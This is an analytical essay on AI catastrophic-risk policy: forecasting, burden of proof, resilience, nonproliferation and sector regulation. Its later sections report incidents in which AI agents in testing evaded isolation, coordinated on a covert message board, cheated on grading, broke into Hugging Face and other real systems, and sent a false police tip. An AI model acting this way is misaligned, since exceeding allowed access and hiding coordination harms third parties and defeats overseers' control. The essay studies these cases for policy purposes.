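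The distinction helps identify questions on which research is likely to be useful. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore want governments to make reducing uncertainty a goal in itself, by funding research on risks, monitoring how people use AI and telling researchers what evidence would be useful. But the distinction can't show that a danger deserves less attention. Astronomers kept measuring YR4 even though the true risk might have been zero, and they had until the possible impact in 2032 to do so.

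Waiting for evidence is riskier with AI than with the asteroid. The most informative evidence about advanced AI may come from building it, whereas watching an asteroid does not make it more dangerous. There is also no known date by which the answer is needed. With AI, the probability of catastrophe depends partly on what people decide to do. If forecasters give a low estimate because they expect governments to step in, it would be a mistake for governments to cite that estimate as a reason not to act.

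The AI Futures Project compares the treatment of speculative risks with early responses to COVID-19. On 3 March 2020 the economist Tyler Cowen described two schools of thought. "Growthers" extrapolated from the exponential spread in Wuhan, while "base-raters" thought that the world seldom changes quickly and that the worst predictions depended on unproven assumptions. The growthers were right, but one example proves little, and the AI Futures Project acknowledges that the 1910 scare over Halley's Comet was unfounded. Earlier pandemics also provided a reference class for COVID-19, whereas AI has none. The AI Futures Project replies that many people still dismissed the possibility of a pandemic for lack of evidence, and that great uncertainty does not justify acting as if safety were certain.

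### When may a government act on a contested forecast?

Governments often act on poor evidence, so the weakness of the forecasts would not by itself rule out drastic measures. Narayanan and Kapoor add the principle that a state should not limit freedom because of controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject. They reason that someone who publishes odds for the Kentucky Derby doesn't have to explain them, because readers are free to ignore them. But a government ban on open-weight models is binding, so the official behind it must be able to explain it to the people who lose access, and that explanation has to come from the forecaster in the first place.

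Narayanan and Kapoor added political evidence in 2025. Sceptics of catastrophic risk had united in 2024 during the debate over an AI safety bill in California. Some were companies protecting their own interests, but others were scholars and advocates of progress. In Narayanan and Kapoor's experience, many in this group mainly objected that the government was exceeding its authority by acting on premises they did not share. This suggests that governments will meet resistance if they ignore the principle, but it does not show that the principle is correct.

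The principle applies to licences and bans, but not to public spending on research or on defences against attack, a distinction Narayanan and Kapoor make themselves. It therefore allows a great deal of government action against catastrophe, as long as that action doesn't stop people from building or using AI.

The harder problem for Narayanan and Kapoor's principle is the word "reasonable". Some reasonable people reject a 10 percent estimate, and others reject an estimate near zero. If a government permits AI development, people who believe the higher number must live with a danger they never agreed to. They could say that the government has exposed them to that danger because of a controversial belief that AI is safe. The principle doesn't protect them, because under it, a ban limits freedom but exposure to someone else's risk does not. Many legal traditions treat the two differently, but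 the 2024 essay assumes the difference without arguing for it.

### Does uncertainty count against restriction too?

Alexander's 2023 Astral Codex Ten post describes a "safe uncertainty fallacy", which is to argue that because nobody can predict what AI will do, it will be fine. He directed the charge at Cowen, who had called existential risk from AI a distant possibility, like every other imagined future. Alexander asks what people would do if astronomers saw an alien starship a hundred miles long approaching Earth. They would have no base rate or theory, and they would not find that reassuring. Listing a hundred things the aliens might want and giving each a 1 percent chance would not make anyone safer.

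Narayanan and Kapoor avoid the plain form of this mistake. They say governments should act on AI risk and choose policies that suit a range of estimates and do some good even if the risk is negligible. But they also write that restrictions on AI development are unnecessary and "likely to increase x-risk" (existential risk). Here they are comparing the chance of catastrophe with and without restrictions, having just argued that nobody can estimate such chances.

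We can sometimes know the direction of an effect without knowing its size. For example, we can know that seat belts reduce deaths on a road without knowing its exact death rate. Restrictions on AI are harder to judge because they can reduce some risks while increasing others, as Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge in their 2025 essay. Limiting powerful models to a few companies, rather than releasing them openly, might help contain a superintelligence but makes ordinary failures more dangerous. Which effect is larger depends on how likely a dangerous superintelligence is, so anyone who says that restrictions make things worse overall is assuming that its probability is fairly low.

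The policy recommendations in "AI as Normal Technology" also assume that superintelligence is improbable or far off. The paper asks governments to prefer measures that do no harm if the reasoning behind them turns out to be wrong. Most of its recommendations meet that test, including whistleblower protection and early warning systems, but open model releases and wider access to AI do not. The paper says these would help if AI is normal technology but might make a superintelligence harder to control, so it recommends that governments pursue them cautiously and stay ready to change course. But nobody can recall a model once thousands of people have downloaded it, so a later change of course would apply only to new models. Accepting that risk is reasonable if superintelligence seems improbable or far off, but much less reasonable if its probability is simply unknown.

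Molly Hickman, a product manager at Metaculus, makes a more general form of this criticism in *A Case for Nuanced Risk Assessment* (2024). Hickman argues that everyone who takes a position on policy has some model of what will happen, whether or not they attach numbers to it. Hickman asks those who say restrictions would increase the risk to say by how much, and those who say good policies suit a range of estimates to say what range. Words such as "negligible" also express a probability, but readers understand them differently.

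Hickman's own example shows that numbers can expose a contradiction, though Hickman intended it to show a different advantage. A sceptic puts the risk of extinction from AI at one in a million and gives a 1 percent chance to an AI-enabled cyberattack that shuts down the US power grid for a day. If the attack happened, the sceptic would raise the extinction estimate to one in a thousand. These beliefs contradict each other because a 1 percent chance of a one-in-a-thousand risk already contributes one in 100,000, which is ten times the sceptic's total. Anybody can find this error in the written numbers, but not in a statement that the risk is negligible but a major cyberattack would be worrying.

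Narayanan and Kapoor express beliefs of this kind in their other writing. In September 2025 they wrote that keeping AI under control without first aligning it with human values is possible, does not seem particularly hard and needs no scientific breakthrough. Anyone who believes that must think a loss of control fairly unlikely. They also wrote that their whole thesis might be wrong, and that this is more likely if AI achieves recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems repeatedly build better ones. They give no figure, but they rank probabilities and say what would change them, which is most of what Hickman asks for.

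They can reply that holding a belief is different from imposing it on others. They do not object to companies or private citizens using forecasts, and they support using forecasts of AI milestones in public policy. They object only to using estimates of extinction risk to justify restrictions. This position is consistent, and it makes the burden of proof the central question.

### Who has to prove what?

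Narayanan and Kapoor devote much of the 2024 essay to reasons why forecasters might exaggerate the risk, and say in a footnote that there are also reasons why they might underestimate it. They leave these out because they think the burden of evidence falls on people who give high estimates, since those estimates are used to justify limits on freedom. If anyone argued for restrictive policies because the risk was low, they say, low estimates would need the same scrutiny.

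This works well against arguments that rest on a specific estimate. If an official proposes to ban open-weight models because the risk of extinction is 10 percent, the official should have to show where the 10 percent came from. Replying that the true figure might be higher does not meet that requirement.

The footnote's rule works less well for decisions that restrict nobody. President Trump's refusal to allow a slowdown depended on a low estimate as much as a ban would depend on a high one. Under the rule, nobody has to defend the low estimate, because letting companies continue limits no one's freedom. But if that estimate is wrong, the people who die will lose more than a developer would have lost by waiting. The rule also doesn't exempt Narayanan and Kapoor from supporting their own claim that restrictions are likely to increase the danger, since by ordinary standards whoever makes a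 claim has to support it.

Other writers place the burden of proof on the companies. The title of Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* (2026) states the simplest version. Several heads of AI companies have said publicly that their technology might cause a catastrophe, and on this view they should have to show that it won't before they continue developing it. Weak forecasts then count against development, because a company that can't estimate the risk can't show that it is low. Applied strictly, the rule would forbid a great deal, since no one can prove that a new technology will never cause a disaster. It also gives companies a reason to stop admitting their worries.

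*High-stakes uncertainty warrants caution and research* sets a less demanding standard. It treats a risk as credible if there is even a 1 percent chance that, within a decade, people will develop technology that nobody could be confident humanity would survive. This is a weaker claim than a 1 percent chance of catastrophe, and many people who give low estimates of extinction would accept it. The conclusion is correspondingly modest, since it calls for urgent research and precautions without specifying which ones. Narayanan and Kapoor could agree to much of that, because they also want research and early warning.

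Another reason for delay does not depend on probabilities. Narayanan and Kapoor compare the present to the start of the industrial revolution, when trying to predict electricity would have been futile. In the Jotwell review, Ohm takes this to mean that new AI safety laws would be premature because they would aim at the wrong targets. This is a good reason not to write detailed rules for machines nobody has built, but it is less persuasive against a halt, which does not require predicting what the machines will be like.

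### What is left without the numbers

If a government ignored every catastrophe estimate, high or low, Trump and Lind's version of the case would lose its main premise, that catastrophe is unlikely. Its supporters could still argue that organisations test AI systems on small tasks first, or that killing everyone would be extremely hard. These arguments are useful, but concluding from them that catastrophe is unlikely enough to leave alone takes the same kind of personal judgment that the government had rejected.

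Part of Narayanan and Kapoor's case would survive without any well-founded estimate of the risk. A government that accepted their view of the burden of proof would not impose a ban, because it would have no such estimate to justify one. But it could not claim that a ban was unnecessary or would make matters worse, because both claims depend on how likely a dangerous superintelligence is. A government that placed the burden of proof on developers could respond to the same uncertainty by stopping them.

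The version of the case that Khan and Pascal support never relied on a forecast, so it would hold up fully without any estimates. But neither of them argued that governments should rule out stronger measures later, so critics of ordinary regulation have less reason to oppose this version than the rest of the case.

Those critics would also lose their comparison with reactors and aircraft, which depends on the 1 percent figure. They would instead have to argue that AI companies, like reactor operators, must first show that the risk is below a limit.

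## How are resilience and sector rules meant to limit catastrophic harm?

Governments can prepare for a disaster without knowing how likely it is, so Narayanan and Kapoor base their policy on resilience instead of an estimate of the risk. They take their framework from two legal scholars at Arizona State University, Marchant and Stevens (2017), who in *Resilience* divide the ways of governing a new technology into risk analysis, precaution, liability and resilience.

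### Four approaches to a new technology

Marchant and Stevens classify each approach by whether it acts before or after harm occurs and whether it tends to permit or prohibit the technology. They also give an example of where each approach should be the main one used.

| Approach | When it acts | Tendency | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Risk analysis | Before harm | Permits | A new chemical |
| Precaution | Before harm | Prohibits | Genetic modification of a flu virus |
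| Liability | After harm | Prohibits | A self-driving car accident |
| Resilience | After harm | Permits | Artificial intelligence |

Risk analysis means estimating a danger from scientific evidence and then reducing it to an acceptable level. It suits new chemicals because laboratories can test them on cells and animals. But analysts have to fill gaps in the data with assumptions, which can strongly affect the results. Estimates of the risk from dioxins and furans, two groups of toxic chemicals, can differ 1,600-fold even when they are based on the same experimental evidence.

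Precaution means holding a technology back until someone shows it is safe. Marchant and Stevens recommend it for experiments that make the H5N1 flu virus more contagious, because an escape could be catastrophic and irreversible. They object to using it more widely mainly because it usually ignores the benefits people lose while they wait.

Liability makes whoever causes harm pay for it, which compensates victims and gives companies a reason to be careful. It did too little for the hundreds of thousands of workers who developed mesothelioma, a cancer, after exposure to asbestos. A company may also be bankrupt by the time its victims sue. This matters especially for catastrophes, since a company can't lose more than it owns, however much damage it does.

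Resilience lets people use the technology while they prepare for what might go wrong. Marchant and Stevens compare it to how an electricity company handles a severe storm. The company tries to limit how many homes lose power, and then to restore power quickly to those that do.

In their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor choose resilience because they think nobody can reliably identify the risks of AI before people use it, which is a problem for both risk analysis and precaution. They rate liability higher than either, but worry that it could lead to disputes over who caused a harm and discourage useful work.

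Narayanan and Kapoor use a broader idea of resilience than Marchant and Stevens. Marchant and Stevens mostly mean measures that take effect after harm has occurred, and they see an advantage in deferring most of the expense until then. Narayanan and Kapoor include measures that stop a shock, such as the theft of a powerful model or a sudden improvement in what bioterrorists can do, from causing any harm at all. An email filter that blocks every malicious message would count, even though nobody has anything to recover from. The broader version protects people better, but it requires much of the spending in advance.

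Marchant and Stevens's reason for placing AI under resilience is also dated. In 2017 they called the dangers of superintelligence "diffuse and distant" and concluded that these did not justify giving up AI's benefits. They also wrote that the case for precaution is much stronger when the likely risks are serious and irreversible. Someone who expects superintelligence within a few years could therefore accept their whole framework and place AI under precaution, alongside the flu virus. Marchant and Stevens want governments to combine all four approaches, and to rely less on precaution where strong resilience measures are in place. By that standard, a government must build the defences before citing them as a reason to leave AI unrestricted.

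### What resilience includes

Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups. They call three of the groups "no regret" policies, which would help however AI develops.

- **Society in general.** Governments would protect institutions that AI may weaken, such as the free press and fair labour markets.
- **The capacity to respond.** Governments would fund research on AI risks, hire technical experts, cooperate with other countries and require developers of high-stakes systems to disclose more about them.
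- **Direct defences.** These include early warning systems, protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers, compulsory reporting of harmful incidents, and incentives for software developers to search their own code for flaws with AI.
- **Wide access and divided control.** Governments would encourage competition and open models, make AI available to defenders, and spread oversight among several regulators.

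The measures for wide access and divided control are the exception, because they could make a superintelligent AI harder to control. The measures for society in general are the least directly related to catastrophe. A free press and secure jobs would help a country through many kinds of upheaval, but they would do little to stop an epidemic.

Marchant and Stevens add legal tools for correcting mistakes. One is a sunset clause, under which rules expire after a fixed period, often five years, unless the government renews them. Another is compulsory review. In 1990 California's air regulator ordered large carmakers to make 2 percent of their sales zero-emission vehicles by 1998 and 10 percent by 2003, and promised to review the programme every two years. The reviews eventually led it to relax the targets. An AI regulator could use such reviews to tighten rules as well as loosen them.

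They also recommend stockpiles, backup systems, product recalls and "kill switches" that disable a harmful technology. A kill switch is useful when one company runs an AI system on its own computers, but it offers little protection against an open-weight model because nobody controls all the copies.

### Interrupting a phishing attack

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) divide the path from AI development to harm from misuse into five stages: someone develops a capability, it spreads to users, one of them uses it dangerously, that use causes an initial harm, and the harm has wider effects. Restrictions on AI act on development and spread. The measures they call adaptation act on the later stages, given the AI that is already available.

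In the main example, a criminal uses a language model to write phishing emails tailored to the employees of an arms manufacturer. The criminal fools one employee and gets into the company's files. The criminal then sells weapon designs to a foreign government, which copies a weapon or learns how to defeat it, and people die as a result.

The company can make the attack harder to start by keeping employees' names and contact details private. If the emails arrive anyway, staff training and automatic warnings make them less likely to succeed. The company can also limit sensitive files to a few people, who need a colleague's approval to open them. It can plant false documents among the real ones so that, after a theft, the buyer can't be sure which designs to trust.

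Narayanan and Kapoor would not rely on the model to refuse harmful requests. A model asked for a persuasive email can't distinguish a marketer from a thief, because the rest of the plan exists only in the attacker's software. Access to the user's personal data could help, but that data would be another target for thieves. They accept that training models to refuse discourages casual attackers.

This argument is strongest for tasks with many innocent uses, such as writing email, and weaker for requests that few honest people make. If a company blocks detailed help with making a virus more contagious, it inconveniences some scientists, but far fewer people than if it blocked persuasive writing.

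### Interrupting a biological attack

A terrorist trying to cause an epidemic must complete more steps than a phisher, and needs materials, equipment and practical skill as well as information. In their May 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor recommend defences at these steps in addition to screening orders of synthetic DNA. Governments could track access to dangerous materials and ask trusted experts to try to make dangerous substances with AI's help, to find gaps in the controls.

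Other defences act after the pathogen is released. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, the policy researcher Helen Toner suggests better disease monitoring, stockpiles of protective equipment, antiviral drugs that work against many viruses, and factories that can quickly make more vaccines. Toner is not a biosecurity expert and offers the list as a sketch. Most of these measures would also help against a natural pandemic, so they would be worth funding even if no terrorist ever used AI for a biological attack.

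A calculation with invented numbers shows the strength and weakness of such layers. Suppose an attacker must get past three independent barriers, each of which stops 90 percent of attempts. One attempt in a thousand succeeds, so a hundred attempts have about a 10 percent chance of producing at least one success. Now suppose AI helps attackers at every step, so that each barrier stops only 80 percent. Eight attempts in a thousand succeed, and the chance of at least one success in a hundred attempts rises to 55 percent. Adding a fourth barrier that stops 90 percent lowers that chance to about 8 percent.

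The calculation supports Narayanan and Kapoor's view that better defences can make up for more capable attackers. But the barriers have to improve as attackers do, and real barriers are rarely independent. A single engineered epidemic could also kill millions, whereas companies suffer successful phishing attacks and learn from them.

For some harms there may be no time to recover. In *Resilience to Unexpected Impacts of Emerging Risks*, an international guide, Florin (2018) recommends combining precaution with resilience when a threat could be severe but is poorly understood, partly to keep critical decisions reversible. Publishing the weights of a model that could help a terrorist would be an irreversible decision.

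Many of the defences work before anyone dies. Screening stops an order before the attacker has a pathogen, and even after a release an epidemic takes time to spread, so early detection can save many lives. This argument is less convincing for an AI system that escapes human control, because if it could defeat all the defences at once, nobody would be left to improve them. Narayanan and Kapoor argue that secure infrastructure and existing checks on important decisions would help against such a system too. Toner, who otherwise shares much of their outlook, is much less hopeful that society could adapt to machines more capable than people, because society has no experience of that problem.

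### What a sector regulator can do

A rule on AI models applies before anyone knows all the ways people will use them. A sector regulator can examine a particular product where it operates, compare it with the alternatives and withdraw permission for that use alone.

Narayanan and Kapoor's main example is self-driving cars. Waymo deployed its cars cautiously and had the best safety record. Cruise was more aggressive, had worse results, and fell behind Waymo partly because it lost its licence. Uber had to sell its self-driving unit, which was notorious for its lax attitude to safety. Narayanan and Kapoor believe safety helped determine which companies succeeded, though they credit regulation with only a "small but helpful role". The cases fit their argument, but there are only three, and the companies differed in many ways besides safety.

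Medicine shows why it matters where a tool is used. The software company Epic built a tool to predict sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. It seemed accurate in the company's own tests, but in hospitals it missed two-thirds of cases and overwhelmed doctors with false alarms. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so it relied partly on the diagnosis it was supposed to predict. No general test of a model's power would reveal this mistake, but a medical regulator can ask how a tool performs on real patients before hospitals depend on it.

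Sector rules can also limit the damage from a failure that nobody predicted. In the Flash Crash of 2010, share prices fell suddenly, and automated trading probably contributed. Regulators responded with new limits such as circuit breakers, which pause trading after a sharp fall, regardless of what kind of program or person is selling.

This approach works less well when harm is hard to trace to a product. Narayanan and Kapoor cite social media, where researchers still disagree about how much damage recommendation algorithms do and regulators have been slow to act. They expect some uses of AI to be more like social media than cars. Transport regulators have also had a century of accidents to learn from. Regulators could not learn to prevent an AI catastrophe this way, because the first one might be too large.

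General-purpose agents, AI systems that carry out long tasks on their own, may fall between sectors, leaving no regulator responsible for all of their behaviour. A self-driving car stays on the road, but an agent might write software, move money and enter another company's computers in the same afternoon. RAND, an American policy research organisation, expects misbehaving AI to become a permanent risk for businesses and countries. After OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, the Institute for Law & AI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* warned that American state laws may be poorly suited to such events, and that the European duty to report them also has important limits.

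Supporters of sector rules can argue that any damage would still have to occur in a particular sector. A financial regulator, for example, can require banks to withstand intruders, whether human or AI. Ordinary regulation also includes rules that apply across sectors, such as liability and incident reporting. Narayanan and Kapoor generally want regulators to focus on how people use AI, but they would require transparency from developers.

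Protecting likely targets works for banks, which already have strict supervisors and money for security. It is less reassuring for the schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies that Narayanan and Kapoor themselves describe as under-defended. It also gives nobody the authority to inspect an AI agent before it causes harm. Requiring developers to report dangerous behaviour during testing would fill part of that gap without licensing every model, but somebody would still have to decide which agency receives the reports and what it may do about them.

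### The case against nonproliferation

The main alternative is to keep dangerous capabilities away from attackers. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025) argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* that terrorists and other rogue actors will find it easier to cause a catastrophe if AI systems with the skills of expert hackers and virologists become widespread. They propose tracking advanced chips, protecting model weights from theft and building safeguards that stop models from assisting attacks.

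Narayanan and Kapoor object first that such a policy would be hard to enforce. Criminals can ignore a licence, and watching large data centres becomes less useful as training gets cheaper. Toner distinguishes the best model at any given time from a fixed level of capability. The best model keeps getting more expensive to train, so only a few organisations can build it and a government can watch them. But the danger that a novice could engineer smallpox depends on a fixed level of capability, which quickly gets cheaper to reach. Bernardi and colleagues cite an estimate that OpenAI's GPT-3 language model cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, another company claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth as much.

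Toner asks readers to imagine that nuclear weapons had developed in the same way, with each new design needing less uranium. Governments could at first have tracked large stocks of uranium, but eventually they would have had to watch anyone with enough land, because ordinary soil contains traces of it. Controls on AI would also have to become more intrusive each year to achieve the same result. Narayanan and Kapoor therefore challenge supporters of restrictions to say how far they would go, and whether that includes approving every model release or restricting the movement of researchers between countries.

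Narayanan and Kapoor also object that restrictions concentrate power. A policy of distrusting users leaves a few companies in charge of the most capable systems, and it can affect how those companies design AI. A developer might give a model access to a user's search history to detect bad intentions, or let it make safety decisions on its own. They think such choices give AI systems the autonomy and access that restrictions are supposed to deny them. This is a fair criticism of those designs, but it doesn't apply to restrictions such as better security for model weights, which gives a model no new autonomy or access.

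Finally, they fear single points of failure, such as the leak of a closely held model. Narayanan argues that nonproliferation makes such shocks more sudden when they come, because hospitals and power companies would face the new capability without having adapted to weaker versions.

That is a strong reason not to rely on restriction alone, but restriction could still help as one defence among several. In the calculation about biological attacks, denying a capable model to most attackers would act like one more barrier. A restriction reduces overall safety only if it weakens the other defences by more than it adds, for instance by making governments complacent or keeping useful tools from defenders. Bernardi and colleagues recommend adaptation as a complement to controls on AI, not as a replacement for them.

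### Can the defences arrive in time?

Slow rulemaking is a serious problem for resilience. Marchant and Stevens point out that major American regulations often take six to eight years to complete, while Narayanan and Kapoor estimate that the capabilities of the best models become widely available within a few months. If both figures are right, a defence that needs a new regulation could arrive years after the capability it was meant to counter.

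Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky (2026), in *Load-Bearing*, warn that operators of American critical infrastructure are adopting AI faster than anyone can protect their systems against the risks. The OpenAI Foundation's *Resilience in the age of AI* offers electricity as a model, since successive layers of protection made it safe enough for a child to use a light switch. But it describes AI as moving at unprecedented speed, which leaves less time to add similar layers.

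Financial incentives and politics also slow this work. The Federation of American Scientists (2026) reports concerns that incentives and liability rules often reward companies for accumulating risk instead of investing in security. Narayanan and Kapoor write that resilience requires legislators, several agencies and thousands of local organisations to act together, in a country where many people can block a decision. Restricting an AI company can be much simpler, because the president may be able to do it alone. They consider this a reason to repair ordinary government, but that would also take time.

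Toner offers the best reply, which is to use what she calls an adaptation buffer, the period between when experts can see a dangerous capability coming and when attackers can easily get it. During that period, governments and companies can repair software with the best models, buy protective equipment and plan for recovery, and few of these steps need new regulation.

Governments can lengthen the buffer by detecting dangers earlier, for example through trials that measure how much a model helps people with the steps of making a biological weapon. They can also delay wide access for a limited time. Toner supports such delays, though she opposes trying to keep capabilities scarce indefinitely. An American executive order of June 2026 was a modest step in this direction. According to Small Wars Journal (2026), it set up a voluntary 30-day government review before companies release their most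 capable models, and directed the Treasury to coordinate the search for software flaws.

Thirty days is enough to warn software companies and repair some urgent flaws, but not to rebuild a hospital's computer systems or develop a vaccine. Toner accepts that the buffer may be too short, especially if AI advances so fast that several new threats arrive together. Clark reports in *Import AI 468* that the AI company Thinking Machines considers its way of releasing open models safe only if defences keep pace with them.

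On 10 November 2026, Narayanan, Kapoor and Rishi Bommasani announced a research organisation to work on these problems, the Societal Transformation and AI Bottlenecks Lab (STABL). In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) call resilience "the most neglected component" of the defences against AI risks and say it must become central. They treat alignment, the effort to make AI systems act as people intend, as only one part of those defences, and they expect highly capable models to remain widely available.

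Kapoor and colleagues position STABL between the view that superintelligence will remove every institutional obstacle and the view that AI should fit into institutions as they are today. They reject both, using drug development as an example. AI may find promising drugs faster, but clinical trials still take years. They want to study whether regulators can make testing faster and more efficient, instead of assuming either that AI will make the delay irrelevant or that nobody can shorten it. The same question applies to resilience, where slow institutions are often the obstacle.

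STABL plans to measure AI's benefits and harms and propose ways to strengthen society against shocks. It will also test how well AI agents can do open-ended AI research, because AI that speeds up its own development could leave society less time to adapt. In the first tests, expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents produced. Repeating the tests with newer models could give governments an early warning, but hospitals and power companies would still need the money and staff to act on it.

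## Do the assumptions behind resilience match what AI systems have done?

An early warning helps only if people have time to act on it. Narayanan and Kapoor expect society to have that time because of how they think AI develops and spreads. Four of the assumptions in their 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute are specific enough to check against what has happened in the twenty months since. The two assume that AI's risks arise mainly when people deploy it, that it helps defenders more than attackers, that trained people will keep up with it at forecasting, and that organisations adopt it slowly where mistakes could have serious consequences.

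### Harm before deployment

Rules about how people use AI can do little about a system that causes harm before its release. This happened in July 2026, when OpenAI agents broke into Hugging Face during a test of their hacking skills. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) attributes the break-in mainly to a research model kept for internal use. OpenAI ran the test with fewer safeguards than its public products have, but it had tried to keep the agents apart from one another and off the internet. The agents got around both restrictions, shared what they learned on an improvised message board, and searched other companies' computers for help with the test.

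The test had 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 percent of the tasks that the agents discussed on the message board. Most of the agents had already found the required answers by cheating, but they kept going because they expected the grading software to check how they had got the answers. It didn't, so days of hacking did not raise their scores.

METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a researcher from Redwood Research to investigate. They worked at OpenAI's offices for a total of six days, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). The Redwood researcher, Greenblatt (2026), wrote in a summary with the same title that about 1,200 agents used the message board between 7 and 13 July.

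The incident resembles the example of the robot that fetches paperclips, except that OpenAI did not stop its agents when they first misbehaved. In late May, a team at the company noticed agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet. In early July, the agents' activity knocked out an internal service, and the security staff rebuilt it. The leaders in charge of that repair did not know how much the agents had been communicating, so OpenAI restarted the tests. By 8 July the agents had a new message board. OpenAI connected its agents to the break-in only on 20 July, about eight weeks after the first observation and four days after Hugging Face publicly disclosed it.

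The 2025 essay also predicted that agents trained to pursue one narrow objective over a long period would be "more ineffective than they will be dangerous" in the real world. These agents gained no points, so they were ineffective, but they still took control of another company's servers.

Anthropic had similar trouble on a smaller scale. Axios' *Anthropic's models compromised real-world systems during testing* (2026) reported in July that a misunderstanding with a testing partner had left a test environment connected to the internet, and several models had gained unauthorised access to real systems. Anthropic later judged that its models had been misaligned but stuck to the exercises they were given. Each incident involved a single copy of Claude, which never tried to hide what it had done and sometimes tried to stop the task. Claude Mythos 5 still attacked when Anthropic edited the record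 of one case to make it clearer that the target was real, which weakens the possible excuse that Claude took the real systems for a simulation.

In October 2026 Anthropic published *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, which describes actions that Claude took on live websites, including some belonging to US government agencies. In most cases Claude had worked around a restriction instead of stopping. Anthropic called the impact minimal but suspended live internet access for all its internal evaluations. Fortune reported that Claude Haiku 4.5 had sent a false tip about unsolved murders to a Philadelphia police website. The police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting it "unacceptable".

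In *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*, Kapoor and Narayanan (2026) concede that they paid too little attention to risks during development and evaluation, and were too confident that companies would take basic precautions. They maintain that known methods of control would have prevented the Hugging Face break-in, although more capable agents will need better ones. They also think the incidents support what they call the continuity hypothesis, because the agents' behaviour became public while the agents were still far from causing serious harm and bad at covering their tracks, and society reacted fiercely.

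One of the investigators, writing in a personal capacity in *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*, is more pessimistic and calls the attack a major warning shot that "might be the last one we get". Both sides see the incident as a warning but disagree about whether there will be others before something much worse happens. The answer depends on whether more capable agents will be as easy to catch. The July case is only modest reassurance, because OpenAI had evidence of the problem for weeks and did not understand it.

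A defender of the original assumption can say that connecting an agent to working computers is a form of deployment, whether or not the company sells the product. That is reasonable, but it makes the assumption much less useful for policy, because a regulator would then need to supervise what happens inside AI companies. The incidents don't show that most of the danger arises before release. The damage was limited, and criminals who attack companies with AI mostly use models that anybody can obtain.

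### Who could have stepped in?

A sector regulator would have had little authority to prevent the Hugging Face break-in. OpenAI was testing an unreleased model on its own computers, so there was no medical device to approve or lending decision to review. No American agency oversees software platforms such as Hugging Face in the way bank supervisors oversee banks. The agencies whose websites Claude used can secure those sites, but running them gives the agencies no power over Anthropic's testing.

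The courts can act afterwards. In November 2026 California sued OpenAI, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, the Los Angeles Times reported. Kapoor and Narayanan want policymakers to make clear that companies are liable for what their agents do. But somebody still has to find out what happened, and METR's investigators could enter OpenAI's offices only because OpenAI let them.

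The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes a fuller inquiry that would establish which safeguards were active, whether training had reinforced the misbehaviour, and whether the developer's planned fixes would address the cause. METR accepts that this could take weeks or months. In a comment under *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior* on the forum LessWrong, a reader criticised OpenAI's restrictive terms for access. They proposed a law compelling companies to admit investigators after serious incidents, with access like that given to the National Transportation Safety Board when it investigates American plane crashes.

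Compulsory accident investigation is an ordinary kind of regulation, so supporters of the normal technology view could accept it. But it would apply to AI developers themselves, whatever sector their customers work in. Kapoor and Narayanan have moved in this direction. Besides transparency from developers, they now want standards for how AI companies govern themselves, to end the companies' habit of moving fast and breaking things.

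### Attack and defence in cybersecurity

Narayanan and Kapoor expected AI to favour defenders because a company can search its own software for flaws and fix them before an attacker finds them. Google, for example, added language models to the tools it uses to test open-source software. Narayanan and Kapoor concluded that restricting AI's ability to find flaws would be counterproductive unless the balance between attack and defence changed.

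The largest attempt to give defenders this advantage is Project Glasswing. According to the Pittsburgh Technology Council, an industry association, Anthropic launched the project with large software vendors, cloud companies and infrastructure organisations to find and repair software flaws before attackers could exploit them widely. Anthropic said its Mythos model had discovered flaws, some unnoticed for years, in major operating systems and browsers. These discoveries support the view that AI helps defenders. But the defenders' advantage lasts only while attackers lack a similar model, so it depends on the kind of temporary restriction that Toner supports.

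Defenders also have to fix the flaws they find. In *Security leaders say the next two years are going to be 'insane'* (Otto, 2026), three security experts said in March 2026 that AI was finding flaws faster than anyone could fix them and that most organisations were unprepared. If a company finds five times as many flaws but its engineers can repair no more than before, most of the newly found flaws remain open to any attacker with a comparable model.

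The Hugging Face incident offers some evidence for resilience. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) credits AI-assisted monitoring with first detecting the intrusion. The company then used AI agents to reconstruct the attack from more than 17,000 recorded events. Hugging Face detected the attack before the developer knew that its own agents were responsible, which is how resilience should work. But by then the agents had already got in and taken some private data.

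In November 2026 the UK's National Cyber Security Centre reported a marked rise since September in attacks by people using AI agents. Attackers were combining automated tools with cheap open models or illicitly resold access to better ones. CyberScoop reported in *UK cyber agency, threat companies tracking rise in AI-assisted hacks* that the centre found the attacks faster, cheaper and more persistent than before, but not novel, and said good security practice would prevent nearly all those it had seen. Narayanan and Kapoor made the same point about phishing, where defences against human attackers also work against AI. But many schools, hospitals and small agencies do not follow good practice, and they now face more attacks.

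A week later, the UK AI Security Institute published results from its hardest simulated company network in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*. The institute had hardened the network and had not planted any way to break in. Both OpenAI models compromised it without human help in every completed run, and GPT-6.2 Astra's median cost was $168. The earlier GPT-5.6 Sol had never succeeded. In April 2026, the institute had only just seen a first model beat its small, weakly defended network.

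The conditions favoured the attackers. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards, a setup error had given the models extra access at the start, and nobody was defending the network during the attack. Hugging Face's experience suggests that active monitoring matters, so proponents of the normal technology view can fairly say that the test left out an important part of the defence. A trial in which security staff with equally good AI tried to stop the attack would better measure the balance between attack and defence.

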